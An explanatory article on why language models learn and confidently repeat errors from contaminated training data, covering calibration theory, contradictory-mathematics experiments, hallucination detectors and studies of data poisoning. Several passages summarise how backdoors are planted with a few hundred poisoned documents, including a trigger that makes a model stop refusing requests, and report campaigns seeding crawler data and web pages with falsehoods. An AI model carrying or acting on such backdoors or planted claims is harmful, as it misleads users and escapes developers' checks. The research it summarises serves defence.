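# Debugging neural networks that learned errors from bad training data and defend them

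## Contaminated training data and the debugging problem

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and it can learn errors from those that are false, mislabelled or of poor quality. It may then give a wrong answer with high confidence and even defend it when a user objects. Contamination here means any training data from which a network learns something wrong, whether included by accident or on purpose. Debugging a contaminated network means finding the data that caused the error and the parts of the network that now produce it, then removing the error without breaking anything else. Researchers can study this most easily in small language models (here, those with at most about eight billion parameters), because they have enough computing power to train the same network several times on different data.

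### How a language model learns

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large amount of text and compare each prediction with the token that actually follows. The penalty for a bad prediction is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The training program then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each of the network's weights moved slightly, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

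This procedure does not test whether the text is true. Suppose a half-trained model reads "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.3. If the document continues with "Canberra", the loss is −ln 0.6, about 0.51. If the document wrongly continues with "Sydney", the loss is about 1.20, and training corrects the model more strongly towards "Sydney" than it would have towards "Canberra", because the model gave "Sydney" a lower probability.

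After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, often questions paired with answers. Many then add preference training, in which people or another model compare candidate answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization. Bad data can enter at any of these stages. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the network at different points in training, and a debugger who has them can go back to one saved before the suspect data came in.

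Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and another block that processes each position separately. The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. The four small transformers that Krestnikov (2026) trained from scratch in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* range from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters. The smallest has 4 layers, 4 attention heads per layer and 256 numbers per token. The largest has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768 numbers per token.

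### Confidence and calibration

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. Calibration is the match between that confidence and how often the model is right. If a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 and 80 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 55 are correct, it is overconfident.

Pretraining tends to produce good calibration, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument for why. Let A be the set of all statements to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Suppose we multiply those probabilities by a factor *s*, then rescale all probabilities so they sum to 1. If some *s* other than 1 lowers the loss, training has not reached a minimum. The slope of the loss at *s* = 1 has size |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where p̂(A) is the total probability the model gives to the set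 and p(A) is the set's share of the training distribution. At a minimum this slope is zero, so the two must be equal. Preference training can undo this calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

The distribution p describes the training text, not the world. Kalai and colleagues assume for their proof that this text contains no errors. If it does contain errors, the same pressure makes the model match them. For example, if nine in ten training documents that mention a drug's dose give the same wrong figure, a model that fits its training text well will give that figure a probability near 0.9.

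### The forms that contamination takes

A random error is a false training statement that follows no pattern. A systematic error is one falsehood repeated consistently, or one false rule applied throughout the data. Krestnikov built corpora with each kind of error from the same material. Each corpus held 5,000 mathematics problems, and each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version, every incorrect solution contained its own arbitrary error. In another, a single false rule produced all the incorrect solutions to a given type of problem. A second pair of corpora used altered Wikipedia paragraphs. One swapped each name for a random name of the same type. The other swapped names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan", every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and the false statements still supported one another.

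Whether the errors are random or systematic affects what the network learns. Krestnikov measured how much probability the trained model put on the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every incorrect one that the error generator could have written. A model that copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0%, somewhat favouring the truth. With systematic errors it scored 48.8%, which shows no preference, since the small shortfall comes from the lengths of the solutions. The three smaller models showed no preference for the truth even against random errors. Training did favour the truth over one systematic error, a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation, but Krestnikov has no measured explanation for that case.

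*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide that covers error analysis in text-processing systems, recommends systematic errors as the most productive target for repair, because a single fix resolves many failures at once, while random errors have no common cause to fix. The guide is about mistakes in a system's output, but its reasoning probably also applies to training data, where systematic errors are the hardest for training to filter out but also the most likely to have one source that somebody can find.

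Junk text can teach a model to respond badly even when it contains no false statements. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a real pretraining run in which the model's replies to greetings and common questions kept falling into the same patterns. The causes included files full of repetitive configuration content, some of it sensitive, and synthetic examples written to a fixed template.

Mislabelled pairs occur mostly in fine-tuning, where each example matches an input with the output the model should give. For instance, a scathing film review might be labelled "positive".

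Data poisoning is the deliberate contamination of training data to change what a model does. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish it from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Much of the poisoning literature concerns backdoors, which are learned behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a specific word or something as diffuse as a style of sentence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, contrast backdoors with label flipping, which lowers a model's performance overall. A backdoored model still does well on ordinary inputs, so ordinary tests will not reveal the problem. Reading the data may not help either, because in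 what Fendley and colleagues call a clean-label attack, every altered example has a label that a human reviewer would accept as correct. They also point out that nearly all the research concerns text that attackers insert or substitute, rather than text they delete.

These forms overlap. Poisoning usually consists of systematic errors, and Krestnikov treats the false-rule corpora as a model of it.

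### Where it comes from

Scraped text is the most obvious source of errors in large training corpora, which contain many false statements. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of false output but don't analyze it formally because they consider the mechanism self-evident. Later training removes some of the errors a model learns this way, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

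Annotators also introduce errors. A tired annotator makes random mistakes, while one who has misread the instructions makes the same mistake every time. The result can be serious even without an attacker. Li and colleagues list noisy and biased data among the common causes of confident falsehoods.

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and a fault in the generating model or its template ends up in every document that model produces. The fixed-template examples in *No Second Run* originated this way.

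Some people corrupt training data deliberately. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project, launched in January 2026, that asks website owners to feed AI companies' crawlers code containing logic errors. Only one anonymous source supports the claim that its members work at major US AI companies, and it is unclear how many site owners have joined. Companies filter their data before training, as TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes, which makes commercial chatbots hard targets. Specialist models in hospitals or banks often learn from narrower data with fewer checks. Filtering has to be very good, however, because Fortune (2025) reported an experiment in which the same small number of bad files affected both small and large models.

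Some apparent successes of these campaigns involve no contamination of training data. A Reddit forum called r/PoisonAI also began in January 2026 and had 34,000 users by August, according to Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026). In June its members planted web pages falsely saying that the US president had died, and DuckDuckGo's search assistant retrieved and summarised them, reporting the claim as fact. The false claim was not in the model's weights, so retraining would not have fixed the error. Anyone debugging a system that can search the web should repeat the question with search switched off before looking at the training data.

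### The debugging problem

When ordinary software gives a wrong result, a programmer can step through it to find the faulty line, change it and run the program again. A neural network has no such line, only a training set too large for anyone to read and a mass of weights, none of which represents a claim about the world by itself. Asking the network to explain itself does not solve this problem, because the explanation comes from the same weights as the answer. If those weights encode a falsehood, the explanation may well rely on it.

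*Programming with Data* (2026) compares training to compiling a program and a benchmark to its test suite. After each round, a diagnostic program collects the questions that the model got wrong and identifies the concept or reasoning step behind each failure. It then generates new training examples as a patch, and the developers retrain from the same base checkpoint. They mix in some of the original data because a network trained only on patches can lose abilities it had before, a side effect that programmers don't expect from a one-line fix. Diagnosing failures by concept also doesn't identify which document taught the model a particular falsehood.

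*DebugLM* (2026) describes debugging without that link to the data as patching by trial and error. It builds the link in advance by tagging each dataset and training the model to output the right tag whenever a developer puts a special key in front of the prompt. The method identifies a dataset, not a specific document, and it cannot help with a model that wasn't trained this way. The team in *No Second Run* had to work backwards. AI agents traced suspect data through six pipelines and inspected intermediate results at more than 30 processing stages, while people decided what to investigate first and approved the fixes. This was possible because the team had kept the intermediate data, which someone who has only downloaded a finished model does not have.

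### Five questions

Someone debugging a network has to find out whether an answer is wrong, whether the network learned it from training data or guessed it, which data caused it, which parts of the network produce it, and whether the repair worked.

Checking a model's answer requires a reference from outside the model, and preferably from outside the process that made its training data. If the same annotators labelled the training and test sets under the same misunderstanding, a model that learned their errors will still pass the test.

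When a model guesses, its wrong answer need not come from any document in the training data. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model of about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not learned. The theory predicts that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls such answers confabulations, meaning that they are wrong and change arbitrarily with the random seed. The paper's detector samples ten answers to a question, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the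 probability. Ten equivalent answers give 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. Across 30 combinations of task and model, the score separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not catch consistent errors learned from bad training data. This limitation is useful for debugging, because a wrong answer that stays stable across repeated attempts may have been learned from that data. Stable errors can also have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor handling of letters inside tokens, not to false data. Errors learned from training data can also be unstable. Krestnikov's models were trained on a right and a wrong solution to every problem, and a model that splits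 its probability between the two will give varying answers even though it learned both from the data.

Finding the training data that taught a network an error is a separate task from finding the parts of the network that produce it, and the two have different uses. A developer who knows which documents taught the error can remove them and retrain. Someone who has only the finished network may have to work on its weights or activations directly, in which case where the error is located in the network matters more than which data taught it.

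Whether a repair seems to have worked depends heavily on how one measures it. A common test checks whether the model now gives more probability to the correct answer than to one particular wrong answer. Suppose the model puts half its probability on the correct answer and spreads the other half evenly over ten wrong ones. Each wrong answer gets 5%, so the correct one wins every comparison, but the model will still be wrong half the time. Krestnikov found a similar gap in a 3.5-million-parameter model, which gave the correct solution more probability in 71.7% of such pairs but only 18.6% of the total probability when all possible wrong solutions were counted. The 18.6% is low partly because very small models tend to scatter probability over strings they have never seen, but a developer who looked only at the 71.7% would have thought the model mostly right.

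## Why a network is confident in errors it was taught

A network's confidence in an answer depends mainly on how often that answer followed the question in its training data. Its truth matters only indirectly, because true statements tend to agree with one another and errors often don't. When errors agree, a network can learn them as firmly as it learns facts.

### Why probabilities follow frequencies

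Suppose a question appears many times in the training data, and answer *i* follows it in a fraction *fᵢ* of cases. If the model gives answer *i* the probability *qᵢ*, its average cross-entropy loss on the question is

L = −Σ *fᵢ* ln *qᵢ* = −Σ *fᵢ* ln *fᵢ* + Σ *fᵢ* ln(*fᵢ*/*qᵢ*).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the answers in the data, which training cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies. Since ln *x* ≤ *x* − 1, the negative of the divergence, Σ *fᵢ* ln(*qᵢ*/*fᵢ*), is at most Σ *qᵢ* − Σ *fᵢ*, which is at most zero. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when *qᵢ* = *fᵢ* for every answer. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its data, regardless of which answer is true.

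*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) gives the same condition for individual tokens: the loss reaches its lower bound only if the model's probabilities match the frequency of every next token after every context. According to *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), when some tokens never follow a context in the data, a model with finite weights can approach this bound but never reach it. The model always gives those tokens a little probability.

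Suppose a question occurs ten times in the training data, with three right answers and seven wrong ones. If the seven wrong answers are identical, the best-fitting model gives the error a probability of 0.7 and the right answer 0.3, for an average loss of 0.61. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 1.64, so training would lower that probability. Under greedy decoding, where the program always outputs the most probable answer, the trained model gives the wrong answer every time. In the Qwen2.5 models discussed in "Locating the error inside the network", contamination similarly moved probability to the false answer without adding indecision.

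If all seven wrong answers are different, each gets a probability of 0.1. The right answer still has only 0.3, but that is now the highest probability, so greedy decoding gives the right answer every time. The two cases differ only in how much the errors agree. In both, 70% of the data is wrong, and a program that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities will be wrong 70% of the time.

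Many systems decode between these extremes by using a temperature τ below 1, which means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At τ = 0.5, the right answer's chance rises from 0.3 to 0.56 if the errors are scattered, and falls to 0.16 if they are identical. *Transcendence* (2024) likens low-temperature sampling to a majority vote among the experts who produced the training data, and shows that it can make a model better than any one of them. When most of the sources share a mistake, low-temperature sampling makes the model more likely to repeat it.

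### Calibrated to the corpus

Good calibration does not protect a model from taught errors. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested calibration on whole answers. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer.

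Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation extends the argument about frequencies. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, shifting some probability away from its top answers would lower its loss. Training should find that improvement if the model can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. To test this, they trained small add-on modules to make that prediction for Qwen2.5 models. The models whose modules predicted most accurately were also the best calibrated.

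The theory applies when the reference answers come from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose the training data contains 100 questions like the one above, each appearing ten times, seven of them with the same wrong answer. The model answers every question wrongly with a confidence of 0.7. Its answers would match fresh text from the same corpus about 70% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated against that text even though every answer would be wrong when checked against a reliable encyclopaedia.

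### Whether training favours the truth

The derivation describes a model that fits its data perfectly. Real networks have limited capacity and apply what they learn from one question to others, so training might favour true answers more strongly than their frequency in the data would predict. Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact* (November 2026 version) measures the size of this effect in experiments with contradictory mathematics.

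Krestnikov trained each size of transformer from four random starting points. The models read one character at a time and learned from step-by-step solutions to problems in arithmetic, factorisation, equation solving and differentiation. For example, 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* simplifies to 2*x* + 15. A random error in the last step might give 2*x* + 11, while the false rule *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c* gives 2*x* + 5. (How networks learn faulty procedures in general is the subject of the section "Wrong procedures".)

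The measure described earlier, which Krestnikov calls the aggregate share, is

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(each possible false solution)].

A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%, however many false solutions divided the other half.

With random errors, the share rose with model size and passed 50% only at 86 million parameters, reaching 59.0%. With false rules, it stayed between 43.5% and 48.8%, and between 46.7% and 49.3% when counting only problems where both solutions had the same length. The 86-million-parameter model thus moved about nine points of probability from random errors to the truth, but none from a false rule to the truth.

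The low scores for the smaller models don't show that they favour falsehood. Krestnikov also trained models on a corpus with no false solutions at all, where the share should be 100%. The smallest scored only 64.1% because of the scattering mentioned earlier. A second contradictory corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or a false solution but not both, was easier to learn from:

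| Share of probability on the correct solution (%) | 3.5M | 12M | 26M | 86M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both solutions to each problem, random errors | 18.6 | 31.6 | 44.1 | 59.0 |
| One solution to each problem, random errors | 50.2 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| One solution to each problem, false rules | 47.3 | 49.2 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| No false solutions in the data | 64.1 | 93.2 | 97.3 | 99.7 |

The two corpora give closely matching results at 86 million parameters, where the scattering is negligible. Below that size their results differ, and the bias in the measure could hide a small preference for the truth.

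With greedy decoding, which doesn't require a list of false solutions, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of 500 problems after training with random errors, but only 35.5% after training with false rules. The gap was at least ten percentage points at every model size. But some of it may arise because random errors divide the probability of a wrong answer among several answers, as in the example with seven wrong answers.

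### Why the first results looked stronger

The first version of Krestnikov's paper, published in March 2026 as *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, relied on pairwise accuracy, which compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. This measure exaggerates the preference for truth when many different errors are possible, because each error has only a small part of the total probability of false answers. At 86 million parameters, pairwise accuracy was 87.4%, 37 points above chance, while the aggregate share was only nine points above chance.

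The November version withdraws three claims. The first was that the preference for truth grows as the false system becomes more complicated. When Krestnikov raised the number of competing false rules from one to ten, the smallest model's pairwise accuracy rose from 46.6% to 88.3%, but its aggregate share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. The extra rules had mostly spread the probability of false answers across more of them. The second claim was that consistent errors push the truth below chance, but this result turned out to reflect the lengths of the solutions. The third was that the preference for truth appears at every model size.

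The one exceptional false rule corrupted only the first multiplication. Against it, the correct solution received 62.6%, 63.0%, 57.5% and 55.6% of the probability, from the smallest model to the largest. Each problem had only one false solution, so the result cannot be explained by probability being split among several false ones, and scattered probability would have lowered the correct solution's share. Conflict between a false rule and other material in the corpus may also favor the correct solution. When the problems included steps that checked the results another way, the smallest model's pairwise accuracy against a false rule rose from 47.2% to 70.9%, but Krestnikov did not measure the aggregate share in that experiment.

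### Errors a model can predict

Another experiment suggests that random and systematic errors affect models differently mainly because systematic errors are predictable. Krestnikov trained models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on arithmetic problems with several possible false answers. When the false answer was picked at random, the models assigned 54.5% to 56.8% of the probability to the correct answer. When a single visible digit in the problem determined the false answer, a pattern the models could learn, they assigned only 43.1% to 44.7% to the correct one. When the false answer depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the correct answer's share rose back to nearly 50%.

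This doesn't prove that the models came to prefer the false system. With the one-digit pattern, the correct answer still had about 65% of the probability at 474 million parameters, counting only that answer and the false one the pattern selected. The models may have become less sure of the correct answer in general. Still, the results suggest that people screening training data should worry most about errors that a model could predict from the input, however complex the rule behind them.

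Frequency also affects the two kinds of error very differently. When 70% of the training solutions followed false rules, the 3.5-million-parameter model preferred the false solution in 85.3% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90.4%. (Pairwise accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false solution.) Random errors were much less harmful. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that only matched frequencies would give the truth a 20% share, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%.

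Evidence from natural text is more limited. On the altered Wikipedia paragraphs, models trained with consistently swapped names preferred the original paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not filter out the false version. These measures can't show the effect of random swaps, because even paragraphs with a single name had about 2,800 possible replacements, and an 86-million-parameter model trained on clean text put only 5.6% of the probability on the right one. All of the models are also far smaller than commercial chatbots, and Krestnikov makes no claims about those.

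### Taught errors and guesses

A model can also state falsehoods it wasn't taught. The peer-reviewed paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that pretraining leads to such errors even when all the training data is true.

Their proof turns the language model into a classifier. Let *E* be the set of plausible false statements and *V* the set of valid ones. The classifier calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Its test consists half of valid statements from the training distribution and half of randomly chosen false ones. The theorem then says that

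rate of false output ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where δ is the calibration gap at that threshold, which pretraining tends to make small. If a person's birthday is absent from the training data, no classifier can tell the true date from the 364 false ones. A calibrated model that produces birthdays must therefore get many of them wrong.

A related bound gives the estimate that a model will get about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of them appear only once in its training data. It rests on Alan Turing's idea that the fraction of a sample seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. The bound starts with the fraction of birthdays that appear once and subtracts δ, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model, and two corrections, 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a billion examples,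 each correction is about half a percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated model would still get about 19% of birthdays wrong. The bound is uninformative for the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the data and which models rarely get wrong.

Repeating a true fact in the training data reduces a model's need to guess, but repeating a false statement raises the probability the model assigns to it. If a corpus consistently said that the capital of France was Lyon, a model trained on it would have plenty of data on the question and would still be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect errors in the training data to add to the rate of false output that their theorems predict.

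### What low confidence can reveal

Guesses and taught errors usually have different probability distributions. A well-calibrated model that has never seen a person's birthday should give each date a probability of about 0.3%. Its answers will vary, and semantic entropy can flag them. In a medical example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

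A score computed only from a model's output probabilities can't distinguish a well-taught error from a well-taught fact. A model that gives the truth 0.7 and a falsehood 0.3 has the same set of probabilities as one that gives the falsehood 0.7 and the truth 0.3. In the example with ten occurrences, the entropy is 0.61 when the wrong answers are identical, and greedy decoding gets the question wrong. When the wrong answers all differ, the entropy is 1.97, and greedy decoding gets it right. A detector that flags high entropy would therefore flag the right answer before the wrong one. If 95% of the answers in the data were the same falsehood, the entropy would be only 0.20.

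Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly detectors do on repeated errors. They drew 15 samples for each question and called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. They then tested how well several detectors could separate correct answers from errors of each kind. The results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, on science questions, are typical. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance:

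| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The result for semantic entropy partly follows from the test's design, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of variation. The drop for the probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, is more informative because the selection did not use activations. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause but did not test this, so the study doesn't show how many of the errors came from false training data. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors were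 much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so.

Asking a model the same question twice and withholding inconsistent answers can still remove many errors. Kalai and colleagues had four large commercial models do this with 4,326 factual questions. Their published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28–47% of questions, depending on the model, to 9–20%. The remaining errors were those where the model judged its two answers consistent. The check also withheld some correct answers, lowering accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points.

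Later training can make even guesses harder to spot. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model: the pretrained one, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one that had also been through direct preference optimization. The last was much worse calibrated than the other two. Across the models they tested, miscalibration after such training was usually overconfidence. If a checkpoint from before preference training is available, it is therefore worth measuring confidence on that one as well.

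Comparing different models catches repeated errors better than asking one model again. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made self-consistent errors. In Tan and colleagues' tests, even a second model with three billion parameters improved detection. This check will probably fail if both models learned from the same false source, so the second model should come from a developer who, as far as anyone can tell, used different data.

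## How much bad data it takes, and whether small networks are more exposed

A few hundred bad documents can change how a network behaves, but some changes require bad data to make up a large part of the training set. The amount depends on what the network learns from the bad data and on how much clean data covers the same topics. Model size also matters, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether larger networks are more or less exposed.

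### Corrupted answers in fine-tuning

In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) fine-tuned 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on partly corrupted data. They started with 11,265 instructions with suitable answers, then corrupted the answers by reversing the letters, reversing the word order, swapping in the answer to an unrelated instruction, or substituting a counterfactual answer. A larger model wrote the counterfactual answers, which followed the form of the request but contradicted its content. In one example, the clean answer was that the universe has no borders and the counterfactual answer was that it does.

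The team corrupted 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers and then asked the models 2,018 new questions. Another model judged whether each response followed the corrupted pattern (adherence), whether it was accurate and whether it was grammatical. Before judging the accuracy and grammar of reversed text, the team turned it back round. All 23 models received the reversed answers, but only the 12 that already followed instructions received the unrelated and counterfactual ones. The averages were roughly as follows:

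| Corruption | Adherence | Accuracy | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed letters | Near 100% from 25% contamination | Near 0% from 25% contamination | Below 20% |
| Reversed words | Near 100% from 25% contamination | 45% at 25% contamination, then lower | Below 20% |
| Unrelated answers | Rises slowly, near 100% only at full contamination | Falls steadily from 80% to 0% | Near 100% |
| Counterfactual answers | Levels off near 70% | 25% at high contamination | Near 100% |

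The damage from counterfactual answers is the hardest to notice. Before the experiment, the instruction-following models answered between 42% and 97% of the questions correctly. Heavy counterfactual training reduced this to about 25% on average, but their grammar stayed almost perfect. An automatic score for how close a response is in meaning to the correct answer also stayed between 75% and 85%, about as high as for the better models before the experiment, because a false answer uses many of the same words as a true one. A developer who checked only for fluency and relevance would approve a model that got about three in four questions wrong.

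Unrelated answers took over completely only when no clean examples remained, whereas many models adopted the counterfactual pattern when it covered just a quarter of the data. This fits the difference between random and systematic errors in Krestnikov's experiments, since a model can predict a contradiction from the question but not an unrelated answer.

The test questions did not come from the fine-tuning data, so the models could not have memorised false answers to them. They had learned a general tendency to contradict correct information, which was probably still in their weights.

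The exact figures warrant some caution because Scaria and colleagues compared the corrupted models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on the clean version of the same data. Fine-tuning itself may therefore account for some of the lost accuracy. It is also unclear why the models reversed nearly every response when only 25% of the training answers were reversed. A model that matched the frequencies in its data would reverse about a quarter of its responses.

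### Backdoors from 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a backdoor takes far less data. The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise.

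The team measured the effect by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means that predicting each token is, on average, as hard as choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger indicated visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the backdoor did not work.

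Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one, yet the result was the same despite the roughly 22-fold difference in share. The number of documents also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, the team resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to stop refusing requests after a trigger.

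Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. All three versions of the backdoor worked almost perfectly at first, but they faded at different speeds depending on how Souly and colleagues had spread the poisoned examples through training. They draw no conclusion about which arrangement lasts longest because they had only three versions to compare.

None of these backdoors is a false belief, and the figure of 250 may not apply to false beliefs. The previous section's argument about frequencies suggests why. The trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so gibberish follows it every time, however much other text the corpus holds. When a false claim is about a familiar subject, the corpus also contains true statements of the same fact, which train the network against the claim.

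Suppose one clean document in ten million states a certain fact, and 250 poisoned documents contradict it. A corpus of one billion documents would contain about 100 true statements of the fact, so 71% of all statements about it would be false. A corpus of 20 billion documents would contain about 2,000 true statements, and the false share would fall to 11%. A larger corpus therefore offers some protection for a claim like this, but much less for an obscure claim that clean text hardly ever mentions.

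### False claims in pretraining data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested the effect of false claims directly. They pretrained models with 604 million to seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. In this part of the study, the poisoned text was conversations in which an assistant always gave the same wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as which of two rivers is longer, or always preferred one product to its rival. The team used 50 comparisons of each type and wrote 50 versions of each question, 40 for training and ten for testing. The questions contained no trigger, so the error could reach any user who asked about the subject.

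The team then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and applied direct preference optimization, but the models still made the false claims. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, a seven-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller, at 121,500 square miles to California's 126,500. Texas is more than one and a half times as large as California, so the model gave false figures that matched its false answer. General training in helpfulness probably contains almost nothing about the area of Texas, which would explain why it did not correct the claim.

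Zhang and colleagues counted a claim as successfully planted if the model gave the false response a higher probability than the true one, however small the difference. They also used much more bad data than the backdoor experiments did. Their 0.1% share came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. If the 100 comparisons shared them equally, each had a million tokens. A smaller share might have been enough, since a gibberish backdoor in their study survived later training at only 0.001%.

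Medical misinformation can also have an effect at that lower share. In January 2025, Alber, Oermann and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* that used the Pile, a large public collection of training text. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and the Pile contained more than 14 million references to these topics. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields with false articles written by another language model. The resulting models gave more false answers on the targeted topics and produced more harmful content on other medical subjects.

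When the team lowered the share of misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained false information. That figure includes any errors that a model trained on clean data would have made, so it overstates the effect of the poisoning. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where Oermann works, the increase in the risk of medical harm was still significant.

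Five standard medical benchmarks showed no difference between the poisoned models and the clean ones. One likely reason is that a benchmark averages over many subjects. If five of its 1,000 questions concern the affected topics, a model that gets all five wrong loses half a percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs. Benchmark questions may also cover something other than the false claim. Neither changes to the prompt nor further training on instructions removed the problem. A program that compared the medical statements in a model's output with a database of established relationships between medical terms did help, catching 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models in a simulation. A developer who suspects a particular falsehood should test for it directly, in several wordings, and not rely on a general score.

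The researchers estimated that reaching the same share in the training data of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model would take 40,000 false articles. This assumes that the harm depends on the share of false articles. If it depends on their number instead, as it did for backdoors, far fewer would be enough. Nobody in these studies held the number of false medical articles fixed while enlarging the corpus, so the experiments don't show which assumption is right for factual claims.

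### Junk text and damage to the rest of the model

Bad data can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on corpora that contained either gibberish or unexpected switches into French. They compared each model with a clean one of the same design and defined the damage at a poisoned share ε as

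Δ(ε) = (poisoned model's perplexity on clean text) / (clean model's perplexity on clean text) − 1.

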